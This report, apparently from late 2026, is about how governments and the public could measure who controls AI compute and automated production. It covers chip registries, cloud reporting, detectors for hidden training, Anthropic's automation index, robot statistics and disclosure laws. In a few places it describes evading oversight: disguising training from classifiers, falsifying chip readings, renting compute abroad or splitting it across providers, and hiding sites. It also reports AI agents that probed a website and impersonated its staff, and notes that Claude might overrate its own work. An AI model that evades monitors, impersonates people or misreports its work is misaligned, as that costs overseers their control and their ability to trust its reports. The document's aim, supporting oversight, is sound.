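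Even the power figure is only an upper limit, because it measures how much electricity a site can draw, and the owner may run it at half load. A thermal camera or an electricity meter could help estimate the actual load, but answering the remaining questions requires records from someone who did business with the owner or the user.

### Following the chips

Chip makers know who buys their chips, and a registry would collect that information in one place. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a high-end AI chip. Each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to remove or copy. Auditors could then compare the registry with the chips they found in data centres and hold the last registered owner responsible for any that were missing.

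The check works like an ordinary stocktake. If manufacturers had shipped a million chips to a country, and its companies could show inspectors 950,000 working chips and 20,000 broken ones, somebody would have to explain the other 30,000. Epoch AI already does a crude version of this when it compares the compute at known sites with its estimate of total sales. Its confidence interval is wide, with between about 20% and 70% of the world's AI compute outside its database, and a real ledger would make the comparison much more precise. For now, nobody can easily tell whether a data centre is missing because it is small and unremarkable or because its owner has hidden it.

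A chip factory might not report all of its output. Sastry and colleagues think this would be difficult on a large scale, because auditors could compare reported output with the materials the factory bought, and because a secret factory anywhere near the state of the art would be extremely hard to build. It is still unclear how to attach a cheap identifier to a chip without damaging it. A new registry would also be incomplete at first, because companies have already installed millions of chips that were never tracked.

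Location checks would make it harder to register a chip in one place and ship it to another. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. The signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,500 km. Servers in several cities could narrow the area down, though probably to a region rather than a particular building.

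The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists chip location among the things inspectors could verify today or in the near future. It also notes that a developer could get around such a check by renting chips in another country instead of moving them. A registry would correctly record that an American company owned a chip in Ohio even if a developer on another continent had rented it for the year.

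This problem is less serious for economic concentration than for export controls. A registry of large holdings would show directly whether five companies owned 71% of the world's compute or 83%, so the public would no longer depend on one research group's estimates. It would do much less to show whether one developer had quietly rented most of that compute.

### What cloud providers know

Cloud providers can supply much of the information a registry leaves out. They have contracts with their customers and usually bill by the chip-hour, so they know who is renting chips, how many and for how long. Sastry and colleagues propose "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, that would require providers to confirm the identity of large customers and report heavy use to a regulator.

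A bill can be informative even if the provider never looks at what the customer is doing. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Running at full speed the whole time, the chips would perform about 5 × 10^25 8-bit operations, so the company can't have done a training run of 10^26 operations on them that month. But if it rented the same number from each of three providers, the total could reach 1.5 × 10^26, and none of the providers would see anything unusual. To detect this, a regulator would have to add the bills together and recognise that three customers with different names were the same company.

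Providers may also be able to tell roughly what their customers are doing. A cluster that runs models for the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. Customers encrypt sensitive work and have good reasons to want it private, but a provider can measure the volume of traffic without reading its contents.

The UN board says reporting through cloud providers is technically feasible. In the system it describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before turning on the chips. The rule would apply only to very large training runs. Airlines already check passenger lists and banks check customers' identities under similar arrangements.

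A developer that owns its chips has no outside provider to report on it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about half of the five leading developers' compute, and all three belong to companies that own large data centres. A regulator would learn a lot about OpenAI and Anthropic from providers' checks on their customers, but much less about companies that both build models and own the hardware. To cover those companies, a reporting rule would have to treat a company's own AI division as a customer.

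Providers also have a conflict of interest. Sastry and colleagues warn that providers profit from granting access, and would therefore leave decisions about who may rent compute to public authorities. If only Google knows how much compute its customer and rival Anthropic is using, that knowledge gives Google more power without informing the public.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could try to find out directly what chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits this task into checking that operators' declared uses are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses. To check for undeclared uses, inspectors have to account for all activity at known data centres and look for hidden ones. The proposal combines six layers of checks, some built into chips and some using external devices, so that the system still works if one layer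 fails.

Most tests so far have addressed the narrower question of whether a chip is training a model or doing something else. Training leaves physical traces. It runs data forward through the model, then works backwards through the same calculation to determine how to adjust the model, and repeats this many times. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so power use rises and falls in a different pattern from that of inference (running a finished model).

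*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second, on nine types of chip, over 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. The classifier told training apart from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the model or its data. Accuracy was lower when an operator disguised the training in ways the classifier had not seen.

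The classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Its usefulness depends on how much hidden training there is. If 100 chips out of 10,000 were secretly training, it would flag about 99 of them and about 300 chips doing other work, so only one flag in four would be right. If 5,000 were secretly training, it would flag about 4,945 of them and only about 150 others. Its flags are therefore much more reliable when the hidden training run is huge than when it is small, which suits a regulator concerned mainly with the largest companies.

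Those readings come from the chip itself, so whoever controls the hardware might be able to falsify them. This isn't much of a problem for a cloud provider monitoring its tenants, but a government monitoring the owner of a data centre would need tamper-resistant chips or its own instruments.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such instrument, a probe clamped around a chip's power cable. He recorded the work that the operator had declared and had a program flag anything that looked different, whereas the usual approach is to teach a program to recognise forbidden training. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.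 The method can fail without warning if the recording of permitted work is incomplete or dishonest.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but Kimpson used only a single chip and a small model. If all 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 50,000 an hour. They would have to monitor a sample of chips, or respond only when many raised alarms at the same time. Kimpson also reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a similar measurement of current with a more conventional classifier, and reached 97% accuracy on types of model that the classifier had not been trained on.

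None of these studies tested such a method on a complete commercial data centre. The closest is *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which looks for the regular rhythm of a large training run in the power use of a whole site. If this worked, one meter outside the fence could replace hundreds of thousands of probes. However, the study used only simulated power data, with one large workload running over a background of smaller ones, and real sites may be much messier.

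Inspectors could learn more if the operator cooperated. For example, the operator could give them a log of its jobs and let them rerun a random sample on chips they trust to see whether the results match. The inspectors could then compare the energy all the declared jobs should have used with the site's meter reading. Researchers have proposed each part of this procedure, but no government has yet used it to check a frontier developer.

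| Method | How far it had got by late 2026 | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and cooling estimates | Routine use by Epoch AI and commercial firms | A site's approximate capacity |
| Built-in chip readings | Rahman and Tajdari's tests on nine types of chip | Whether a chip is training |
| Current probe on a chip | Kimpson's test on one chip | Whether its work matches the declaration |
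| Power use of a whole site | Simulation only | Whether a large training run is under way |
| Confidential computing, in which both sides run agreed code on private data | Available on the newest chips, but probably not secure against every government | The result of an agreed test on a secret model |
| International chip registry | Proposal | Who owns how many chips |
| Tamper-detecting power and network meters | Proposal | How hard chips are working and how much they communicate |
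| Repeating samples of logged work | Proposal | Whether declared jobs really took place |
| New chips that can prove what they have computed | Proposal | In principle, almost any fact about a computation |

Experts disagree most about the last row. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others think no one can build a version that rival states could trust. Even on the faster estimate, companies would need several more years to replace enough of the world's existing chips.

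*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is likely feasible for many agreements, even soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. Checking companies on a government's own territory is easier than checking a rival state. The government can send in inspectors, demand invoices and question staff under oath, so it may not need to wait for tamper-proof chips. Much of what a democracy would want to know about its largest companies is already in their billing and scheduling systems.

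### Where the methods run out

Developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Today they mostly keep the chips close together, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, which is slower over long distances. If training spread out, the size of a site would be a less reliable sign of a frontier project. Ownership records and bills would still help if someone combined them across sites.

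More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for any particular capability. Suppose researchers halve the requirement every year. Three years after a government began monitoring training runs of 10^26 operations or more, a run just below that threshold could produce a model that would once have needed almost 8 × 10^26. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will probably still come from those with the most compute, since they can use the better algorithms too. That addresses concerns about which company leads, but not about who can build something dangerous. Better algorithms also let owners do more with the same chips, so a chip count will gradually understate what they can do.

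Some sites may never appear in any record. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though this would cost more. A country that refused both inspectors and a registry could hide a fair amount of compute. But hiding enough to dominate an economy would be much harder, because the owner would have to spend years concealing the power supply, the cooling and the purchase of perhaps millions of chips.

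The growing share of compute used to run models is a more fundamental problem for studying economic power. Most verification research is about detecting whether chips are training models, because it grew out of proposals to limit the training of dangerous models. A company taking over much of an economy's work would use its chips mainly to run models. It might pass every test for hidden training while using those chips to design products, run factories and manage investments.

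Sastry and colleagues note that monitoring compute is less effective for small deployments but can still show who has the largest capacity for inference. Finding out what kind of inference they run would be harder. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies different families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it makes the work take at least 13 times as long, which no commercial data centre would accept. Even a perfect version would identify only the model, not who is using it, because the same model uses a chip in much the same way whether it is drafting a contract for a paying customer or for the company that owns it.

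Network traffic might help show who is using a cluster, since one that ran a lot of inference but sent little data to outside customers would probably be in use by its owner. A regulator would still need to know what the cluster produced for the owner. If it produced software or advice, the evidence would be in the company's internal records. If it produced instructions for machines, the regulator could also check deliveries, electricity bills and finished goods.

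## How could automated production be made visible?

Two companies could own the same number of chips and have very different amounts of economic power. One might rent its chips to thousands of businesses, which decide what to do with them and keep the profits. The other might use its chips to run its own laboratories, investment funds and factories. A chip registry would show the same number for both, so to tell them apart, outsiders would need to know what the AI systems and machines produce, who directs them and who receives the income.

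Much less information about automated production is public. Developers have begun publishing a few figures about the AI working inside their own companies. Statistics on robots go back further but are crude, and company registers often don't show who controls an asset.

### AI labour inside companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. A developer could reveal a fair amount about this internal deployment without explaining how its models work. It could list the models its staff use, when each came into use, and whether customers can buy it. It could also report how many AI agents it runs (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human help), how much of its research is led by AI, and how much of its compute it keeps for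 internal work.

The share of compute that a developer uses internally is probably the most informative measure of its economic control. A developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could raise that share from 30% to 60%, doubling its internal compute from the equivalent of 300,000 H100s to 600,000, without buying a chip or changing anything visible in satellite images. A shrinking share for customers would also suggest that the developer expected to earn more from using its AI than from selling it. Agent counts are harder to interpret, since a company could halve its number of agents by giving each one twice as much to do.

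Stix and colleagues propose that companies extend their safety policies to models that only their own staff use. These policies would include tests for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Written rules would set out who may use each model and for what. A dedicated team would apply the rules, and a board would oversee the team. Companies would share selected information with governments and others who need it, and would plan with governments for emergencies.

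The rules on permitted uses could help make automated production visible, because they would create a record of what each model was for. If a model approved for research began managing the company's investments, someone would have to change the rule or break it. But the board would be part of the company it oversees, and a determined chief executive might replace its members. The report recommends these measures but doesn't test them.

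### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. In August, its model Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic rates research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Epoch AI found that O*NET, the database of about 1,000 American jobs that studies of automation usually use, describes research far too broadly to show which parts AI had taken over. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from level 0, where AI does nothing, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of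 a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's research was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas it measured was at level 5.

The main weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If Claude overestimates its contribution, the index will be too high, and replacing the rating model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's scores. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods. Without a standard, nobody could tell whether a rival that reported 40% was more automated.

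Measures of automation also depend heavily on what they count. Anthropic had already reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of research three months later, because a model can write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person designed.

The index doesn't measure speed either. Treat its percentages as shares of the time the research would take without AI. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. But suppose instead that this work went ten times as fast, another 64% went twice as fast, and the last 10% didn't speed up. Then research would go

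1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10) ≈ 2.2 times as fast

The index would be 26% in both cases. OpenAI similarly says of its own measurements that the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. It tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be due to its agents.

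Anthropic's figures on agents are more direct evidence of how many people a company needs. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 of the billion or more that Anthropic analysed for August. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed about 50. Staff also supervise the agents whose tasks they set, so this review is not the only human check. Still, a small team could review 50 transcripts a week, and a company that can oversee 30,000 agents this way depends on the cooperation of very few people.

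Anthropic also disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, and about 12% of the compute for research done by AI. These figures show how Anthropic divides its research compute, but not how much of its total compute it withholds from customers. A company could also pick a week that makes it look good, so regular reports would be more useful.

### What outside reviewers could and could not confirm

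Before the index, Anthropic relied partly on surveying its staff about how much AI helped them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Even an accurate survey would leave room for argument about how much progress had sped up. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or around 40-fold if staff really were four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. So a reported fourfold gain could mean that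 progress had nearly doubled or that it had hardly changed.

Anthropic later let METR examine internal data and interview researchers. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably caused most of the increase. Including the latest unreleased models raised an estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, while someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. This is good evidence for requiring developers to list the models they use internally.

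But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them because he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

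That defence is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for aggregate figures, such as the number of agents or the share of compute used internally. A competitor could learn little from these figures about how to train a better model.

Tests of AI on ordinary work give some idea of how far automation could spread beyond research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. A developer could therefore have highly automated research while still needing people for much of its other work, and an index that covers only research would not show this.

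### What existing records show about robots and factories

The industrial explosion gets about 1% as much attention as the intelligence explosion, according to Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill. There is correspondingly little data on it. Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of six years for the world's robots, or about 12% growth a year. Their figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that has counted more than four million factory robots.

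Davidson and Hadshar had to add up scattered sales figures to estimate that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. They counted about 27,000 units of one model, 19,000 of another and 53,000 companion robots shipped in 2022, some of which they had probably counted already. They found no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows. Price forecasts have also been unreliable. Goldman Sachs predicted that costs would fall by 15% to 20% a year, then estimated that they had recently fallen by 40% a year.

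A count of robots would miss a lot of automated production. A chemical plant, for example, can run with very few people and nothing anyone would call a robot. Other records can fill some of the gap. Building permits and grid connections indicate a plant's size, customs records and equipment makers' sales show what machinery went into it, and payrolls show how many people work there. If a plant's deliveries tripled while its machinery orders rose and its payroll stayed flat, it would probably be automating. Electricity use alone would be a poor guide, because a furnace uses a lot of power regardless of how many people operate it.

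Official statistics cover output, capital and employment for whole industries, and are often published a year or more late. Statistics offices commonly withhold figures that would reveal a single company's business. This protects trade secrets, but less would be published about an industry as one company came to dominate it. The office would still hold the figures, and a legislature could let it release a few totals for very large producers.

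### An indicator based on doubling times

A simple warning indicator could track how quickly the output of robots is growing. If manufacturers make R₀ robots one year and R₁ the next, the doubling time in years is

D = ln 2 / ln(R₁/R₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An increase from 500,000 to 560,000 gives a doubling time of about six years.

Yearly output gives an earlier warning of fast growth in robot production than the number of robots in use, because that number includes many older robots. Suppose four million robots are in use, manufacturers made half a million last year, and output now doubles every year. After one year, five million are in use. Someone who saw only that increase would estimate a doubling time of about three years rather than one.

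Besides doubling time, the indicator needs a second number, the hours of human work that go into each robot, including work at suppliers. A short doubling time alone doesn't prove that factories are building factories. The numbers of solar panels and smartphones also doubled quickly, and people built those. The figures in this table are invented.

| Year | Robots made | Doubling time | Human hours per robot | Total human hours |
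|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | – | 200 | 100 million |
| 1 | 560,000 | 6.1 years | 190 | 106 million |
| 2 | 700,000 | 3.1 years | 160 | 112 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 110 | 110 million |
| 4 | 1,750,000 | 1.2 years | 60 | 105 million |

In an ordinary boom, total hours would rise roughly with production. Here production grows three and a half times while total hours hardly change, so machines must be doing most of the extra work. A government might start an inquiry when the doubling time fell below two years and hours per robot had fallen for two years in a row. In this example, both conditions would be met in year 3.

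To detect concentration, a statistics office would calculate the doubling time separately for the largest producer and for everyone else. If a company that made 10% of the world's robots doubled its output every year while the others took four years to double theirs, its share would rise to about 35% after three years.

Nobody has tested this indicator, and the two-year threshold is a judgement. Growth from a tiny base would trigger it too easily, so it should cover all industrial robots and not just a new type. It would also count a simple robot arm and a far more capable machine equally unless statisticians adjusted for quality. The hours would be the hardest figure to collect, because a robot maker may not know how many people its suppliers' suppliers employ. Davidson and Hadshar point out that rapid growth in robots won't mean rapid growth in the economy while robots are still far fewer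 than human workers. The indicator would therefore work better as an early warning than as a measure of present power.

### Who owns the assets and who receives the income

The legal owner of a factory is often a company set up to hold only that factory. Beneficial-ownership records are meant to identify the people who ultimately own or control that company.

Ownership registers commonly record only people with more than 25% of the shares or votes, so five partners with 20% each might not appear at all. A person's control can also be much larger than their stake. If a person owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, that person can outvote everyone else at each level but is entitled to only about 13% of the third company's profits. A useful register would therefore record votes as well as shares.

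Joint ventures and long contracts make it harder to see who controls production. Suppose Apex, the fictional AI company, builds a robot plant with a pension fund. The fund owns 51% of the joint venture and receives a fixed return. Apex owns 49%, chooses the managers, supplies the AI that runs the machines, and buys all the output at cost for 15 years.

| Question | Answer | Where the answer is recorded |
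|---|---|---|
| Who holds title to the plant? | The joint venture | Land register |
| Who owns most of the joint venture? | The pension fund | Company register |
| Who decides what the plant makes? | Apex | Private contracts |
| Who gains if the output becomes more valuable? | Apex | Private contracts |

None of the public records points to Apex. The same is already true of tenants at data centres such as Colossus 1, where an ownership register would name SpaceX but not its tenant, Anthropic. Both companies have some control, because Anthropic decides what to run and SpaceX can eventually refuse to renew the contract.

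Accounting rules generally require companies to report their long leases, but a contract for computing capacity can fall outside those rules if the supplier can choose which chips to provide. Outsiders know the size of Anthropic's infrastructure deals because it disclosed them while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that stayed private might never have done so. A register of large automated plants and data centres would be more informative if it named the operator and anyone with a long-term right to much of the output, as well as the owner.

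A company can shift income out of the country where it earned it. If a plant makes $100 million before paying for its AI, and then pays a sister company abroad $90 million for the licence, its accounts will show a profit of only $10 million. Tax authorities already challenge inflated payments between related companies by asking what an unrelated buyer would have paid. That price is difficult to estimate when the AI system's developer sells it to nobody else.

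### Tracing what AI agents do

Ownership records don't show who sent a particular AI agent to place an order, move money or operate a machine. Dean Ball proposes "bounded legibility", meaning that when an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' physical wellbeing or property, someone should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or an organisation that humans control. He limits the proposal to protect privacy, because he thinks free expression requires anonymity and that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

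AI agents have already caused the kind of trouble that makes tracing useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though the agents accessed no private data. The events happened during an outside safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. A website owner in this position may see only an internet address, which could belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers.

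Researchers have proposed agent identifiers to solve this problem. In a simple version, an issuer checks who is responsible for an agent, records the name and gives the agent a digitally signed code. The agent presents the code when it makes a purchase or logs in to a service, and the other party can confirm that the code is genuine without learning the name. If the agent causes harm, a court can order the issuer to reveal the name. Car number plates work similarly. An agent could also use a different code with each business, so that businesses couldn't pool their records to follow one person.

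Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer could leave the identifier out. Businesses could refuse to deal with agents that lack one, but if most did, people would have few ways to use agents anonymously. An agent may also pass part of its task to other agents, and that part could not be traced back unless each of them carried the original identifier.

Another difficulty is that an agent needs its identifier before it does anything harmful, when nobody knows yet whether its actions will be high-stakes. Requiring identifiers only where agents make large payments, transfer property or control heavy machinery would leave most conversations with AI anonymous, but it wouldn't have covered the agents that probed Epoch's website. Ball offers bounded legibility as a principle for future research and doesn't describe a mechanism, so it is unclear when he would require identifiers.

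Bounded legibility would also miss many ways of gaining economic control, because it applies to actions that affect bystanders' safety or property. If a company's agents lawfully bought most of the farmland in a region, there might be no incident to trace. An authority would notice only by adding up purchases across many agents, which separate codes for each business are meant to prevent. Large companies could be required to report totals for all their agents while individuals stayed anonymous. But a buyer could still divide its purchases among dozens of small companies, and identifiers would expose that only if reliable ownership records connected those companies to the same people.

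## What must AI companies and data-centre owners disclose by law?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to report how much AI compute they control in total. In 2024 the US government proposed quarterly reports from anyone with a very large cluster, but it never finalised the rule. Most disclosure laws since then concern dangerous models, and require developers to report serious accidents and explain how they test for catastrophic risks. A company could comply with all of these laws and still take over much of the economy.

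### The reporting rule the United States dropped

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to gather information about the most capable AI models and about large clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained how it would do this in the Federal Register (2024). People and companies in the United States would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

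- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s)

The networking condition left out buildings full of machines that couldn't work on a single task.

The two thresholds fit together. Suppose that the smallest reportable cluster ran at 40% of its maximum speed. The time it would need to reach 10^26 operations is

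10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A cluster at the proposed threshold of 10^20 operations per second could complete a reportable training run in about a month. In 8-bit operations, that threshold is equal to about 50,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 is about 22 times that size. But the proposal didn't specify a number format. H100s are half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so an owner who counted 16-bit operations could have argued that the threshold was 100,000 chips.

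After each notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute are all American, and the rule extended to their foreign branches, though perhaps not to subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Officials could have added up the answers to estimate how much of the world's compute each company owned.

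The public would not have learned any of this, because the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The Commerce Department wanted the data mainly to find out whether the defence industry could obtain capable and reliable models. Its stated concerns did not include economic power.

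The proposal also had gaps. The order called for each cluster's location and computing power, but the questions listed in the draft regulation were all about models, such as who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how it had performed in safety tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected Commerce to ask about hardware capacity anyway. And because the threshold applied to each cluster separately, a company with ten unconnected clusters of 45,000 H100s each would not have had to report any of them, even though together they would have made up over 2% of the world's compute.

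President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reports. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* says the revocation halted both the rule-making and the duty to submit safety test results. The government had already collected this kind of information at least once, through a compulsory survey the bureau sent to AI companies in January 2024.

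### What the rules in force collect

The EU's AI Act comes closest to collecting figures on compute. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how many operations and how much energy it used to train the model, and give this information to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that threshold. The smallest cluster covered by the US proposal could perform that many operations in about three days.

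An official could use these documents to compare how much compute developers had used for training, but would learn much less about how much they used to run their models. The documents might not include anything about a model that a company kept for its own use.

A separate EU rule requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity use, water use and waste heat every year. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for only about 230 chips of the kind in Colossus 2. But the EU publishes only totals, so the public can learn how much electricity a country's data centres use, but not how much any one company uses.

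California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Unusually, these large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition doesn't cover a company lawfully buying up its competitors.

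New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which could make developers' claims more reliable if the auditors are independent.

| Measure and status, December 2026 | Who reports | What | To whom | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Training compute, energy and data; for the largest models, also risks and serious incidents | AI Office | A summary of training data and a list of the largest models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
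| EU data-centre energy reporting: in force | Data centres with 500 kW or more of computing equipment | Electricity, water and waste heat | EU database | Totals only | Set by each country |
| California SB 53: in force | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | Safety plans, reports on new models, serious incidents, risks from internal use | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Plans and model reports only | Up to $1 million per violation |
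| New York RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety plans; incidents within 72 hours | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Plans only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Executive Order 14409: in force, voluntary | Frontier developers that agree to take part | Access to models for cybersecurity testing | Federal agencies | No | None |
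| White House accord: signed, voluntary | Six companies | An outside auditor's findings | Each company's own board | No | None |
| S.5061: bill | Providers of models with dangerous capabilities | Registration; access to the full model | National Institute of Standards and Technology; National Security Agency | Registry only | At least $100,000 a day for withholding access |
| S.5054: bill | Data centres of 25 MW or more | Electricity, water, backup power and land use | Department of Energy and Environmental Protection Agency, or the state | Yes | Up to $50,000 a day, or $100,000 if deliberate |

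None of the measures in force makes a company publish the size of its clusters, and only the EU's rules require figures on how much electricity a data centre uses.

### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The federal government now relies mostly on developers' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, invites them to submit advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also told several departments to develop a classified process for deciding which models to cover. The White House had set up a testing framework by August, but according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, it had not revealed the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

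The government has been more forceful than the order suggests. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Five Democratic senators complained that companies could not tell how such decisions were made. The government could evidently take a leading model off the market without the public seeing the evidence for doing so. Officials might learn from this kind of testing what a model can do, but they would learn little about how much compute its developer has or what else the company owns.

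In September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on supervising themselves. It focuses on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord also calls for companies to put controls on model training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems, and have an outside auditor report to an independent committee, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that this committee is the company's own board.

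Görgen's main objection to the accord is that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. This is a serious defect when it comes to economic power, because a board is supposed to look after the company's interests and might welcome the company gaining control of its industry.

### Senator Warner's bills

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed compulsory rules for models and data centres. His bill on models, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061), would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to hand over everything needed to run the model, including its weights.

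The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer could ignore the guidance and the NSA could not block the release. King & Spalding notes that the bill doesn't specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. After a week's warning, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. That minimum is small for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in about $55 million a day.

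S.5061 has no compute threshold. It would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health. A new board would choose the tests. Fixed compute thresholds miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms become more efficient, and the bill would avoid this problem. But it would not systematically collect information about the hardware behind a model.

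Developers would also have to enter each model in a public registry before introducing it into commerce. A company that kept its best model for itself might argue that it had never introduced that model into commerce. If that argument succeeded, the registry would omit the models that mattered most for economic control.

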